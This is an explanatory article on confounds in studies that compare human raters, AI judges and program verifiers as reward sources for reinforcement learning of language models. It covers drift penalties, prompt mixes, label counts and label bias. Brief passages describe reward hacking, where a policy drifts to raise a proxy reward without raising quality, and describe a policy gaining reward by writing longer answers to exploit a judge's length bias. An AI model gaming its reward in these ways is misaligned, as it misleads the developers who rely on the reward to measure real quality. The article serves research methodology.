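# Confounds in Experiments That Compare Human, AI-Judge and Verifier Rewards

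## What a comparison of reward sources changes and what it must hold fixed

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models use this method late in training, after a model has learned to predict text. The rules of chess determine the reward for a game, but no rule determines one for a summary or a letter of complaint, so developers have to choose a reward source, meaning whoever or whatever decides which outputs earn a reward. The usual sources are human raters, a second language model acting as an AI judge, and a verifier, which is a program that checks outputs. Researchers compare them by training one copy of a policy on each and measuring which copy ends up better. These experiments often change several other things at the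 same time, and the result means little unless the reader knows what they are.

Human raters suit tasks in which quality is a matter of judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of model answers. When asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the longer answer. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a label for the better one.

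An AI judge can do the same job. Lee, Phatale and colleagues used one in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), the best-known comparison of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF). They gave a language model a Reddit post with two summaries, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They showed the judge every pair twice, with the order of the summaries reversed, and averaged the results, because judges tend to favor one position.

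A verifier is a program that can score only tasks with checkable answers. For an algebra problem, it compares the policy's final number with a stored answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. Liu and colleagues point out that such rewards measure only a narrow kind of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone.

### The training pipeline

Training begins with a starting model, which usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. The experiment's arms (the training conditions being compared) should all start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, because a model that already does the task well leaves less room for the reward to improve it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, started every method from the same SFT checkpoint and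 repeated the training with five random seeds.

Human raters and AI judges can score answers to almost any prompt, but a verifier can score only prompts whose answers can be checked. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how a judge was trained to extend reinforcement learning of an Indian-language model to prompts that a verifier can't score. Unless researchers restrict every arm to checkable prompts, changing the reward source also changes the tasks.

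A model then answers each prompt, and the source assesses those answers. The model may be the SFT model, an unrelated one, or the policy itself as it changes. Lee and colleagues had their judge relabel pairs that human raters had already labeled, so both arms learned from the same answers.

The labels vary in number, in the instructions given to the labeler, in the labeler's competence and in form. A human rater usually picks a winner, while the judge in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gave a split such as 0.6 to 0.4, which also shows how strongly it preferred one response.

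Human labels are too slow and costly to collect for every answer a policy produces during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which learns from the labels to predict which answers the labeler would prefer. The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning. Training minimizes the preference loss

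$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $y_{w,i}$ is the preferred answer and $y_{l,i}$ is the other one. The function $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, it assigns a probability of 0.73 to the rater's label, and the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the probability is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31. Liu and colleagues stress that only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

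The other route uses no reward model. A verifier's 0 or 1, or a judge's grade, can serve directly as the reward. Lee and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge graded each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and they rescaled the grade to run from −1 to 1. A human arm with a reward model and a verifier arm without one therefore differ in how the reward is computed as well as in its source.

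Reinforcement learning follows. Its usual objective, in the form that Liu and colleagues give, is to choose the policy that maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Prompts come from the distribution $\rho$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward from whichever source the arm uses. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. It is zero when the two agree and grows as $\pi_\theta$ favors answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The weight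 $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because $r$ is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality they care about (the true reward). A policy that drifts far enough can raise the proxy without raising the quality, which is called reward hacking.

Using the same $\beta$ in two arms does not restrain them equally if their rewards have different ranges. Liu and colleagues show that the policy that maximizes the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta=0.5$, a verifier that gives 0 or 1 raises the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7. A judge whose grades run from −1 to 1 raises the odds of its best-graded answer against its worst by a factor of $e^{4}$, about 55. A comparison should match the drift itself, or at least report it. Lee and colleagues set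 their penalty weight at 0.05, while the language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* used no penalty, so researchers who copy the usual recipe for each reward source may change the penalty along with the source.

Depending on the training algorithm, the choice of reward source can also change which data the policy trains on. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, to GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. With GRPO, a group of answers that all receive the same reward produces no update. If a policy solves a problem one time in ten, 43% of groups of eight answers will fail completely, and a pass-or-fail verifier will give every answer in those groups the same reward. Graded scores seldom tie.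 When the Indic developers mixed judge prompts and verifier prompts at 70 to 30, their sampling procedure discarded 35–49% of the verifier groups and none of the judge groups. On those figures, verifier prompts made up roughly a fifth of the prompts that reached the policy, instead of the planned 30%.

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and researchers must choose one as the result. Lee and colleagues took four candidates with high rewards on validation prompts, had a language model judge each against the SFT model, and read a dozen outputs by hand. They applied this rule to both arms, but it still let an AI judge influence which version of the human-feedback policy was selected. It is unclear which arm gained from that.

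Evaluation comes last, on prompts the policy did not train on. Raters, a judge or a benchmark may score the answers, and the choice of measure can decide the outcome. Training against the judge raised the Indic model's judge score, but on tasks that called for English, the share of its answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

### What counts as a confound

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a change to a given training recipe as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. The recipe covers every controllable part of training, from the data to the random seeds. In a comparison of reward sources, the change is the swap of one source for another. A confound is anything other than the reward source that differs between arms and affects the result. If the arms ran on different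 computers but the policies came out the same, the difference in computers is not a confound.

Statisticians mostly use the word "confound" for data they did not generate, where a common cause affects both the treatment and the outcome. Researchers who train both arms themselves face a different problem, which *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) describes for experiments on text. Suppose an experimenter shows people social media posts with and without profanity. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers comparable, but the profane posts may also be about other topics, in which case the experiment mixes the effect of the topic with the effect of the profanity. The paper's remedy is to change how the experimenter samples the two sets of posts at the design stage. "AI feedback" is a similar treatment because it tends to come with more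 labels and a different labeler competence, and random assignment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the source.

The bookkeeping is simple. Write $Y(s,c)$ for the average outcome over many training runs with source $s$ and all other settings $c$. Let $H$ be the human source with settings $c_H$, and $A$ the AI judge with settings $c_A$. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(A,c_A)-Y(H,c_H)}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{Y(A,c_H)-Y(H,c_H)}_{\text{effect of the source}}+\underbrace{Y(A,c_A)-Y(A,c_H)}_{\text{effect of everything else}}$$

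apart from chance, which several seeds per arm help to estimate. The term that does the work, $Y(A,c_H)$, describes a run that confounded studies leave out: the AI judge under the human arm's settings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy trained on 10,000 human labels beats the starting model in 62% of comparisons, one trained on 112,000 AI labels beats it in 66%, and one trained on only 10,000 AI labels beats it in 59%. Switching from human to AI labels at the same label count lowers the win rate by 3 points, and the extra AI labels raise it by 7. Comparing only the first two runs would show a 4-point advantage for the AI judge and get the sign of the source's effect wrong.

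If the arms differ in several settings, the second term can be split further by changing one setting at a time from $c_H$ to $c_A$, though the size of each piece can depend on the order of the changes. For instance, extra labels may help a large reward model more than a small one. The effect of the source also depends on the settings under which researchers measure it, which is why König and colleagues call theirs a recipe-specific effect. Neither term measures how much of an arm's gain over the starting model came from informative rewards. Measuring that requires a random-reward control, in which the rewards carry no information about quality.

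Some differences are harder to classify. For summarization, Lee and colleagues started the reward model for AI labels from the SFT model and the one for human labels from a plainer checkpoint. They had tried both starting points for each reward model, and the one they used was more accurate on held-out human preferences, by 1.2 percentage points for AI labels and 0.6 for human labels. Using the same starting point for both would have put one arm at a slight disadvantage. Whether it is a flaw to choose settings separately for each arm depends on the purpose of the comparison.

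### Three questions under one headline

Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is meant to measure its estimand, as distinct from the method of calculating it and the result. The question "Are AI labels as good as human labels?" can refer to at least three estimands, and papers conflate them.

The matched-label question is whether it matters that a human gave the label, all else equal. The training algorithm receives no record of who gave each label, so a rater and a judge who labeled every pair identically would yield the same policy, up to chance. A more useful question is whether two equally accurate sources, by some agreed standard, make different mistakes when they provide the same number of labels on the same pairs, and whether the policies pick up the difference. To answer it, researchers must equalize nearly everything in the pipeline. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative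 Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) shows how far they can take this when no humans are involved. It compares a new training signal with other methods, including direct grading by a judge. The new signal and direct grading both use a frozen copy of the same base model to assess answers, and they share the starting point, the data budget, the optimization settings and the drift penalty.

The as-available question is which source is better in the form a developer would normally get. Raters have their usual guidelines and lapses of attention, and a judge has whatever ability current models have. Competence is not a confound here because it is part of what the developer is choosing, but the starting model, reinforcement learning and evaluator still have to match. Such a study must describe the sources as tested, and its answer goes out of date when better judges appear.

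An equal-budget comparison tests which source gives the better policy for the same money. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost about $0.06, including a second pass with the response order reversed, and a human label cost $0.67. They left out the cost of training raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge. At those prices, $6,700 buys 10,000 human labels or about 112,000 AI labels, the two arms of the invented example above.

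Whether the difference in label count is a confound therefore depends on the question. It is a confound when the question is about matched label counts, where the right answer is −3 points. When the question is about equal budgets, the extra labels are part of the effect being measured and the right answer is +4, so cutting the AI arm down to 10,000 labels would remove the advantage under study. König and colleagues would class confusing the two questions as a threat to construct validity, the fit between what an experiment manipulates and what its research question is about. The 4-point gap is a real effect of the labeler and the label count together, and it is misleading only when the headline attributes it to the labeler alone. The −3 is just as misleading when used as advice on what to buy.

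What the arms must share thus depends on the estimand, but the places to look for differences are the same each time.

| Pipeline stage | What can differ between arms |
|---|---|
| Starting model and SFT | Checkpoint; amount of example training on the task |
| Prompts | Kind of task; number; whether the answers are checkable |
| Sampled answers | Which model wrote them; whether they are old or fresh from the policy |
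| Labels | Labeler's competence; instructions; number; winner only or graded |
| Reward model or direct score | Presence of a reward model; its starting checkpoint; scale of the scores |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithm; drift penalty and resulting drift; share of prompts that produce an update |
| Choice of checkpoint | Selection rule; who or what applies it |
| Evaluation | Evaluator and its likeness to one of the sources; measures reported |

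## When the sources are tested on different prompts and answers

Each reward source tends to be used on its own kind of task. Verifiers can score only checkable answers, so developers apply them to maths and code, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) observes. Human preference labels come mostly from chat. On Chatbot Arena, for example, volunteers put their own questions to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. Developers use AI judges where there is no answer key and human raters would be too slow. Comparing a verifier-trained maths model with a chat model trained on human labels therefore largely compares maths with chat.

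In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models on chat prompts, using a reward model built from human preferences, and compared four of them with models that other groups had trained on maths. The chat-trained models led by 10 to 25 points on average on chat and creative-writing benchmarks. The comparison is a fair test of whether maths training carries over to conversation, which was the paper's question. But it is poor evidence that human preferences make a better reward than a verifier does, because the two sets of models were trained on different prompts and some of the maths models had learned largely by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

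### A gap with no source effect in it

Suppose that every reward source raises a policy's score by 10 points on maths and by 2 points on chat. Researchers train a human-label arm on 80% chat and 20% maths, and an AI-judge arm on the reverse, then test each arm on new prompts in the same mix it was trained on. The human arm gains 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points on average, and the judge arm gains 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4. The judge appears 4.8 points better only because its arm had more maths prompts.

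To find where a gap comes from, write $w_{s,k}$ for the share of task $k$ in the prompts of arm $s$, and $g_{s,k}$ for that arm's gain on the task. With bars for the average of the two arms, the difference in average gain splits exactly into two sums:

$$G_A-G_H=\underbrace{\sum_k \bar w_k\,(g_{A,k}-g_{H,k})}_{\text{different gains on the same task}}+\underbrace{\sum_k (w_{A,k}-w_{H,k})\,\bar g_k}_{\text{different mix of tasks}}$$

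In the example, the left-hand sum is zero and the right-hand sum is 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8. If researchers weight both arms to the same mix, the gap disappears whatever mix they choose. With half maths and half chat, both arms gain 6 points.

The mix of prompts matters again when the sources really differ. Suppose the judge arm gains 12 points on maths and 1 on chat, while the human arm still gains 10 and 2. With an even split, the judge arm leads by 6.5 to 6. With 80% chat, the human arm leads by 3.6 to 3.2. Each ranking is correct for its mix, so reporting only one average implicitly assumes a particular use for the model.

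Reweighting corrects for differences in the test prompts but not in the training prompts. The example assumed that an arm's gain on chat does not depend on how much chat it trained on, but for real policies it does.

### Crossing the prompts with the reward

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, and varied only the prompts and the reward. The prompts came from competition maths, from a broader collection of mostly scientific questions with reference answers, or from open-ended chat. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that had no answer key. For the broader questions, the verifier was itself a small model that compared final answers with the key. The table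 gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares open-ended replies with those of a reference model. The untrained model scored 71.6 on MATH500 and 4.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training prompts | Verifier: maths / chat | Reward model: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 79.8 / 29.9 | 78.8 / 34.3 |
| Broader questions with a key | 77.6 / 35.1 | 78.6 / 47.8 |
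| Open-ended chat | impossible | 79.2 / 61.2 |

In the usual comparison, between the top left and bottom right cells, the reward model is 31.3 points ahead on chat. Based on the cell between them, swapping the reward on identical maths prompts accounts for 4.4 of those points, and moving from maths to chat prompts under the same reward model accounts for the other 26.9. Crediting the whole gap to human preferences would overstate their effect on maths prompts about sevenfold.

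The split holds only for that order of changes. The opposite order would require running a verifier on chat prompts, which nobody can do. On the broader questions, the same swap of reward made a difference of 12.7 points, while on MATH500 all five runs landed within 2.2 points of each other. The effect of the reward therefore depends on how much room a prompt leaves for answers to differ beyond the final result. Yin and colleagues repeated one configuration with a second random seed, and most scores moved by up to 2.1 points, so the maths differences are hard to tell from chance.

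The design limits what the experiment shows about human raters because the reward model was trained on preference data that humans and AI systems curated together, and because the prompts differed in wording as well as subject. The maths and broader questions included an instruction to reason step by step and box the final answer, which the chat prompts lacked.

A policy can also score higher because its training prompts resemble the test prompts. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which one model wrote the answers for two training sets, one with real user prompts and the other with synthetic prompts. On held-out user prompts, the policy trained on user prompts earned higher rewards and won more comparisons. If the human arm of a study trains on real conversations and the AI arm on generated ones, the human arm has the same advantage when the test uses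 real prompts.

An arm that uses a reward model has two sets of prompts to match, those the labeler saw and those the policy answers during reinforcement learning. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the policy's prompts while keeping the reward models fixed. They trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored other models' answers, either alone or as part of a wider mixture. Their starting policy solved 46% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, it reached 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's own. Using maths prompts in every arm can therefore put a reward model trained on chat labels at a disadvantage, which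 will look like a weakness of the labeler.

### Who wrote the answers

Two datasets can share the same prompts but have different answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) makes this explicit by giving the human-labeled data its own answer-writing policy, separate from the mechanism that produces the labels. Most comparisons of public datasets confound differences in how the answers were written with differences in how they were labeled.

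Ivison and colleagues compared 14 such datasets by training the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on each and averaging its scores over six categories of skill. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The starting model averaged 56.8. Training on datasets with human labels gave averages between 51.5 and 58.1, and training on synthetic ones gave averages between 56.9 and 61.0. The source of the labels may not explain this difference, because the datasets also differed in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers, in the instructions to labelers and in size, from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000. The closest to a matched comparison is between two AlpacaFarm datasets, one labeled by humans and the other by GPT-4. Those gave averages of 56.2 and 56.9, respectively, but the GPT-4 set had twice as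 many pairs.

Training on the 2024 release of the Chatbot Arena data cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The paper suggests that the volunteers preferred toxic replies. But the volunteers also wrote the prompts, and the result would look much the same if those prompts were the cause, so it is hard to tell afterwards which was responsible.

In an appendix, Ivison and colleagues compared subsets of UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the labeler throughout. They built sets of 10,000 pairs from the answers of strong, middling and weak models, and the resulting policies averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. When they split the data by prompt source instead, the averages ranged from 56.7 to 58.9. They concluded that prompts matter and that the strength of the answer-writer hardly does. The evidence about prompts is weaker than that range suggests, since the lowest average came from a set of 811 pairs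 and the highest from one of about 21,000. Two prompt sources with roughly 10,000 pairs each were only 0.5 points apart. The differences within single skills are more persuasive. Prompts that users had shared from ChatGPT gave the best instruction-following and the worst safety of any prompt source.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached a different view of the answers. Their theory concerns the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of preferred answers in the data and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two are drawn independently, that policy is

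$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ the drift penalty. With $\beta=1$, an answer three times as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones becomes three times as likely, before rescaling. If the rejected answers also come from the reference policy, the two terms cancel and the trained policy simply reproduces $\pi_w$. The labeler affects the outcome only by sorting answers into the two piles, and the models that wrote them have already determined what there is to sort.

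Pan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged their results over three seeds. For each prompt they collected five answers and ranked them with a reward model, which was the only labeler. On UltraFeedback prompts, they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the preferred answer in steps from low to best. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 25.8 to 26.7, 30.9 and 36.5. When they kept the best answer as the preferred one and varied the rejected answer instead, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. In another test they kept the same preferred answers and widened the quality gap by using worse rejected answers, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

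The same design on prompts from Open Assistant 2, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, gave a win rate of 20.9 for best against worst, compared with 36.5 on UltraFeedback. The labeler was the same, so the 15.6-point difference comes from the prompts, the answers and the number of prompts (4,603 versus 41,633). Many published gaps between human and AI labels are smaller.

Studies disagree about how much the preferred answer's quality matters. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on pairs whose better answer came from a weak 3-billion-parameter model did as well as one trained on the official Tülu 3 preference data, averaging 0.4 points higher, although the Tülu answers were far better. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, agree with Pan and colleagues. They kept the distribution of score differences within pairs the same and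 found that pairs with highly scored preferred answers beat pairs with poorly scored ones by 9.35 points. Part of the disagreement may come from how the answers were sorted, since ranking individual answers picks out the best reply to each prompt, whereas grouping them by the model that wrote them mixes a strong model's failures with its successes.

Which model wrote the preferred answer and which wrote the rejected one can matter more than the quality of either answer. He and colleagues built training sets in which half the answers came from the policy's own starting model and half from other models. When both the preferred and the rejected answers came from a mix of these sources, the policy averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks. When every preferred answer came from another model and every rejected one from the starting model, it averaged 15.9, below the starting model's 16.9. They suggest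 that the policy learns shortcuts that identify the writer. The example answers in SFT raise a similar problem, and a 2024 critique of AI feedback by Sharma and colleagues depends on which model wrote them.

### Filters that change the population

Researchers seldom train on everything they collect. Ivison and colleagues dropped ties and multi-turn conversations from the Chatbot Arena data. From a set of maths solutions, they kept only problems that the model had solved at least once and failed at least once, because each pair needs a correct and an incorrect answer. This removes the easiest and hardest problems. Such choices are often sensible, but each changes which prompts the result applies to.

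Keeping only the pairs on which humans were confident makes human and AI labels look more alike. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 600 are clear and 400 are contested. An AI judge agrees with the human label on 90% of the clear pairs and 55% of the contested ones, so they disagree on 24% of all pairs. If only the clear pairs are kept, they disagree on 10%, and the two trained policies will differ less. The study may then report that AI labels are as good as human ones, even though the filter removed most of the pairs on which they disagreed. The same filter can also favor the human arm, because it removes the pairs on which human labels are noisiest but does not screen out those on which the judge is uncertain.

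Such filters also affect the policy directly. He and colleagues had a language model score answers from 0 to 9 and selected pairs by the difference in score. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 produced better policies than pairs with a gap of 4 or more, by 5.4 points on average. A researcher who keeps only the clearest preferences may therefore weaken both arms while making the labels look cleaner.

With verifiers, the filter is the parser, which finds the final answer in the policy's text. Dropping every problem whose answer the parser cannot read removes proofs and explanations and favors problems that end in a single number. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, avoided this by generating tasks whose correct answers a program could compute. Even so, their graph puzzles needed a second language model to put each reply into a standard form before the program could check it.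 They sorted the tasks into difficulty tiers by how many of ten existing models solved them, and training on a mixture of tiers needed as little as a fifth of the examples that training on easy tasks did. They warn against crediting any single factor, because graph size, number of steps and type of question all changed with the tier. If a parser discards hard problems from the verifier arm alone, it could change that arm's result for reasons that are just as hard to separate.

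The most damaging filters depend on the labels. If raters mark many ties and a judge marks almost none, dropping ties leaves the arms with different prompts even if they started with the same ones. Researchers can avoid this by removing a pair from both arms whenever either source rejects it, and by reporting how many pairs of each kind they removed.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have each source label the same pairs of answers, as Lee and colleagues did for summaries. The prompts and answers are then identical, so any later difference in what the policies write comes from the labels. However, the conclusion applies only to that set of answers, which often come from older models. In a study by He and colleagues, pairing one answer from the starting model with one from elsewhere beat using only outside answers by 1.4 points and using only the starting model's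 answers by 2.6, so a result on one mix of answers may not hold for another.

Using only checkable prompts in every arm allows a verifier to be included, but excludes the work for which people use human raters. If Yin and colleagues had confined their experiment to competition maths, they would have found the verifier and the reward model 1 point apart on MATH500 and 4.4 apart on AlpacaEval 2, and would have missed the reward's larger effect on broader questions. Generated tasks like those of Bauer and colleagues give finer control over difficulty, but the results apply only to puzzles the templates can produce.

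Researchers who want to keep all the prompts can report results separately for each kind of task, or stratum, and give the weights used in any average. The strata should be based on something fixed before training, such as subject or the pass rates of outside models. A dataset's name is a poor basis for strata, since 4.4% of the prompts in Yin and colleagues' chat pool were maths and 24% concerned technology and computing. Results for smaller strata are noisier. Each yearly edition of the AIME, a hard high-school competition, has 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. There is also still no verifier score for training on chat. An overall average that counts the missing score as zero, or leaves out chat for one arm only, brings the difference in prompts back into the result.

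## Unequal numbers of labels and different routes to the policy

Two arms can use the same prompts and answers but differ in how many labels they get and how those labels are used to train the policy. An AI judge can label far more pairs than people can for the same money. It can also score new answers while the policy trains, whereas human labels are usually collected once, before training starts.

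### Equal counts, equal spending and equal information

Suppose human raters mislabel 25% of pairs, an AI judge mislabels 30%, and a human label costs ten times as much as an AI label, close to the ratio in Lee and colleagues' estimate. If the human arm has 10,000 labels, the judge arm gets 10,000 in a study with equal counts and 100,000 in a study with equal spending. In a study with equal information, the judge arm gets as many labels as it needs to estimate preferences as precisely as the human arm does, and calculating that number requires a rule for how much information a noisy label provides.

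Consider two answers of nearly equal quality. Write a label as +1 if the rater picks the first answer and −1 if the rater picks the second. Without errors the labels average some small number $\mu$, and their variance is close to 1. If each label now flips independently with probability $e$, the average becomes

$$(1-e)\,\mu+e\,(-\mu)=(1-2e)\,\mu$$

while the variance stays close to 1. The standard error of the average of $n$ labels is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the ratio of signal to error is

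$$\frac{(1-2e)\,\mu}{1/\sqrt n}=\mu\sqrt{n(1-2e)^2}$$

This is the ratio that $n(1-2e)^2$ clean labels would give. The 10,000 human labels carry as much information as 10,000 × 0.5² = 2,500 clean ones, and the 100,000 judge labels as much as 100,000 × 0.4² = 16,000. With 10,000 labels each, the human arm has more information, 2,500 against 1,600, but at equal spending the judge arm has 6.4 times as much. The judge needs 15,625 labels to match the 10,000 human ones. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) finds the same factor in the policy's updates: independent flips shrink the expected update by $1-2e$ and leave the variance of each label unchanged.

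Researchers cannot get the error rate $e$ directly from an agreement rate. Two labelers with independent error rates of 25% and 30% agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of pairs, so they disagree on 40%, which is higher than either error rate.

The rule is accurate only for pairs that are close to even. Under the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu and colleagues show, the information in one comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers the first answer. Random flips change that probability to $q=e+(1-2e)p$, and the share of the information that survives is

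$$(1-2e)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

If random errors flip a fraction $e$ of labels, each label on an evenly matched pair keeps $(1-2e)^2$ of its information about the quality gap. For a pair on which a careful rater would choose the better answer 95% of the time, a flip rate of 25% leaves only about 6%. The loss is larger because the rare labels for the worse answer indicate how large the gap is, and random flips produce many more of those labels than careful rating does.

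Real labelers may not err at random. Liu and colleagues describe a model that multiplies the difference between the two rewards by a reliability parameter, so a less reliable rater errs mostly on close calls. Halving that parameter also cuts the information from a pair with equal rewards to a quarter, but a pair whose better response was preferred 95% of the time before the halving keeps about 80%. Yu compared independent flips with errors concentrated near ties in simulation, at the same overall flip rate of 25%. Independent flips made training collapse, while errors near ties barely affected it. Most of Yu's experiments are on control tasks rather than language models, but the same algebra applies to both. The flip rule is a reasonable first estimate, but it can be far off in either direction when errors depend on how close the pair is.

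### Errors that more labels do not remove

The larger problem is an error that depends on what the answers contain. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a model with a separate flip rate in each direction. Let $\eta$ be the probability that people prefer the longer of two answers. The probability that the label favors the longer one is then

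$$q=(1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta+\varepsilon_1(1-\eta)$$

Suppose a judge flips 10% of the labels when the longer answer is better and 50% when the shorter one is. If both cases are equally common, the judge is wrong on 30% of pairs, like the judge in the earlier example. But on pairs where people are evenly split, its labels favor the longer answer 70% of the time. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of that figure from 4.6 percentage points to 0.46, but the 20-point bias remains. A reward model fitted to these labels gives the longer answer about 0.85 extra units of reward, which the policy can gain by writing longer answers.

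The clearest statistical treatment is in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, which combines $N$ AI labels with a smaller number $n$ of human ones. The method trains on the AI labels, then uses the human-labeled pairs to estimate how much the training loss changes when human labels replace the AI's, and subtracts the difference. The resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by an amount that grows no faster than

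$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}$$

up to constants and a further term for differences in who wrote the answers. Here $v$ measures the flexibility of the class of policies and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and the humans disagree. More AI labels shrink only the left-hand term. The other term shrinks with more human labels or a better judge. At $\nu=0.3$, 10,000 human labels do the work of about 33,000 in that term, so a decent judge stretches human labels a long way without making them unnecessary.

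The experiments provide weaker support than the theorem. In most of them, the "AI" labels were the original labels with 40% flipped at random, which adds noise rather than bias, and the true labels were then restored for a fifth of the pairs. By the flip rule, the restored fifth of $N$ pairs is worth $0.2N$ clean labels and the remaining four fifths only $0.032N$. Most of the information therefore came from the correct labels, and pooling all the labels obscured it. A more realistic test on dialogue used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the biased labeler and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, in place of humans. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. At a low sampling temperature, the policy trained on the pooled labels won 72.3% of comparisons, the corrected method won 79.1%, and a policy trained only on the larger model's labels won 83.7%. The larger model also judged the comparisons, so part of the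 gap may reflect its own preferences.

Other methods try to detect bad labels and give them less weight or reverse them, but they also need trusted labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated both random flips and flips that depended on features of the answers, and it chose every method's settings on clean validation data.

Systematic error also explains why the result of an equal-spending comparison can reverse as the budget changes. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters and were used to train an 8-billion-parameter model by supervised fine-tuning. Buying only weak labels worked best up to $64, a mixture worked best between $64 and $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above that.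 If the weak labels had contained only random flips, the rule would have given one exchange rate at every budget. The pattern fits labels that teach the model quickly at first but then limit it to their own accuracy. An experiment with one all-human arm and one all-AI arm may therefore leave out the best way to spend the money.

### Old answers and new answers

Developers who use human labels usually fit a reward model to comparisons of the SFT model's answers and then freeze it. As training goes on, the policy's answers become less like those the raters saw. A judge or a verifier can score each new answer directly.

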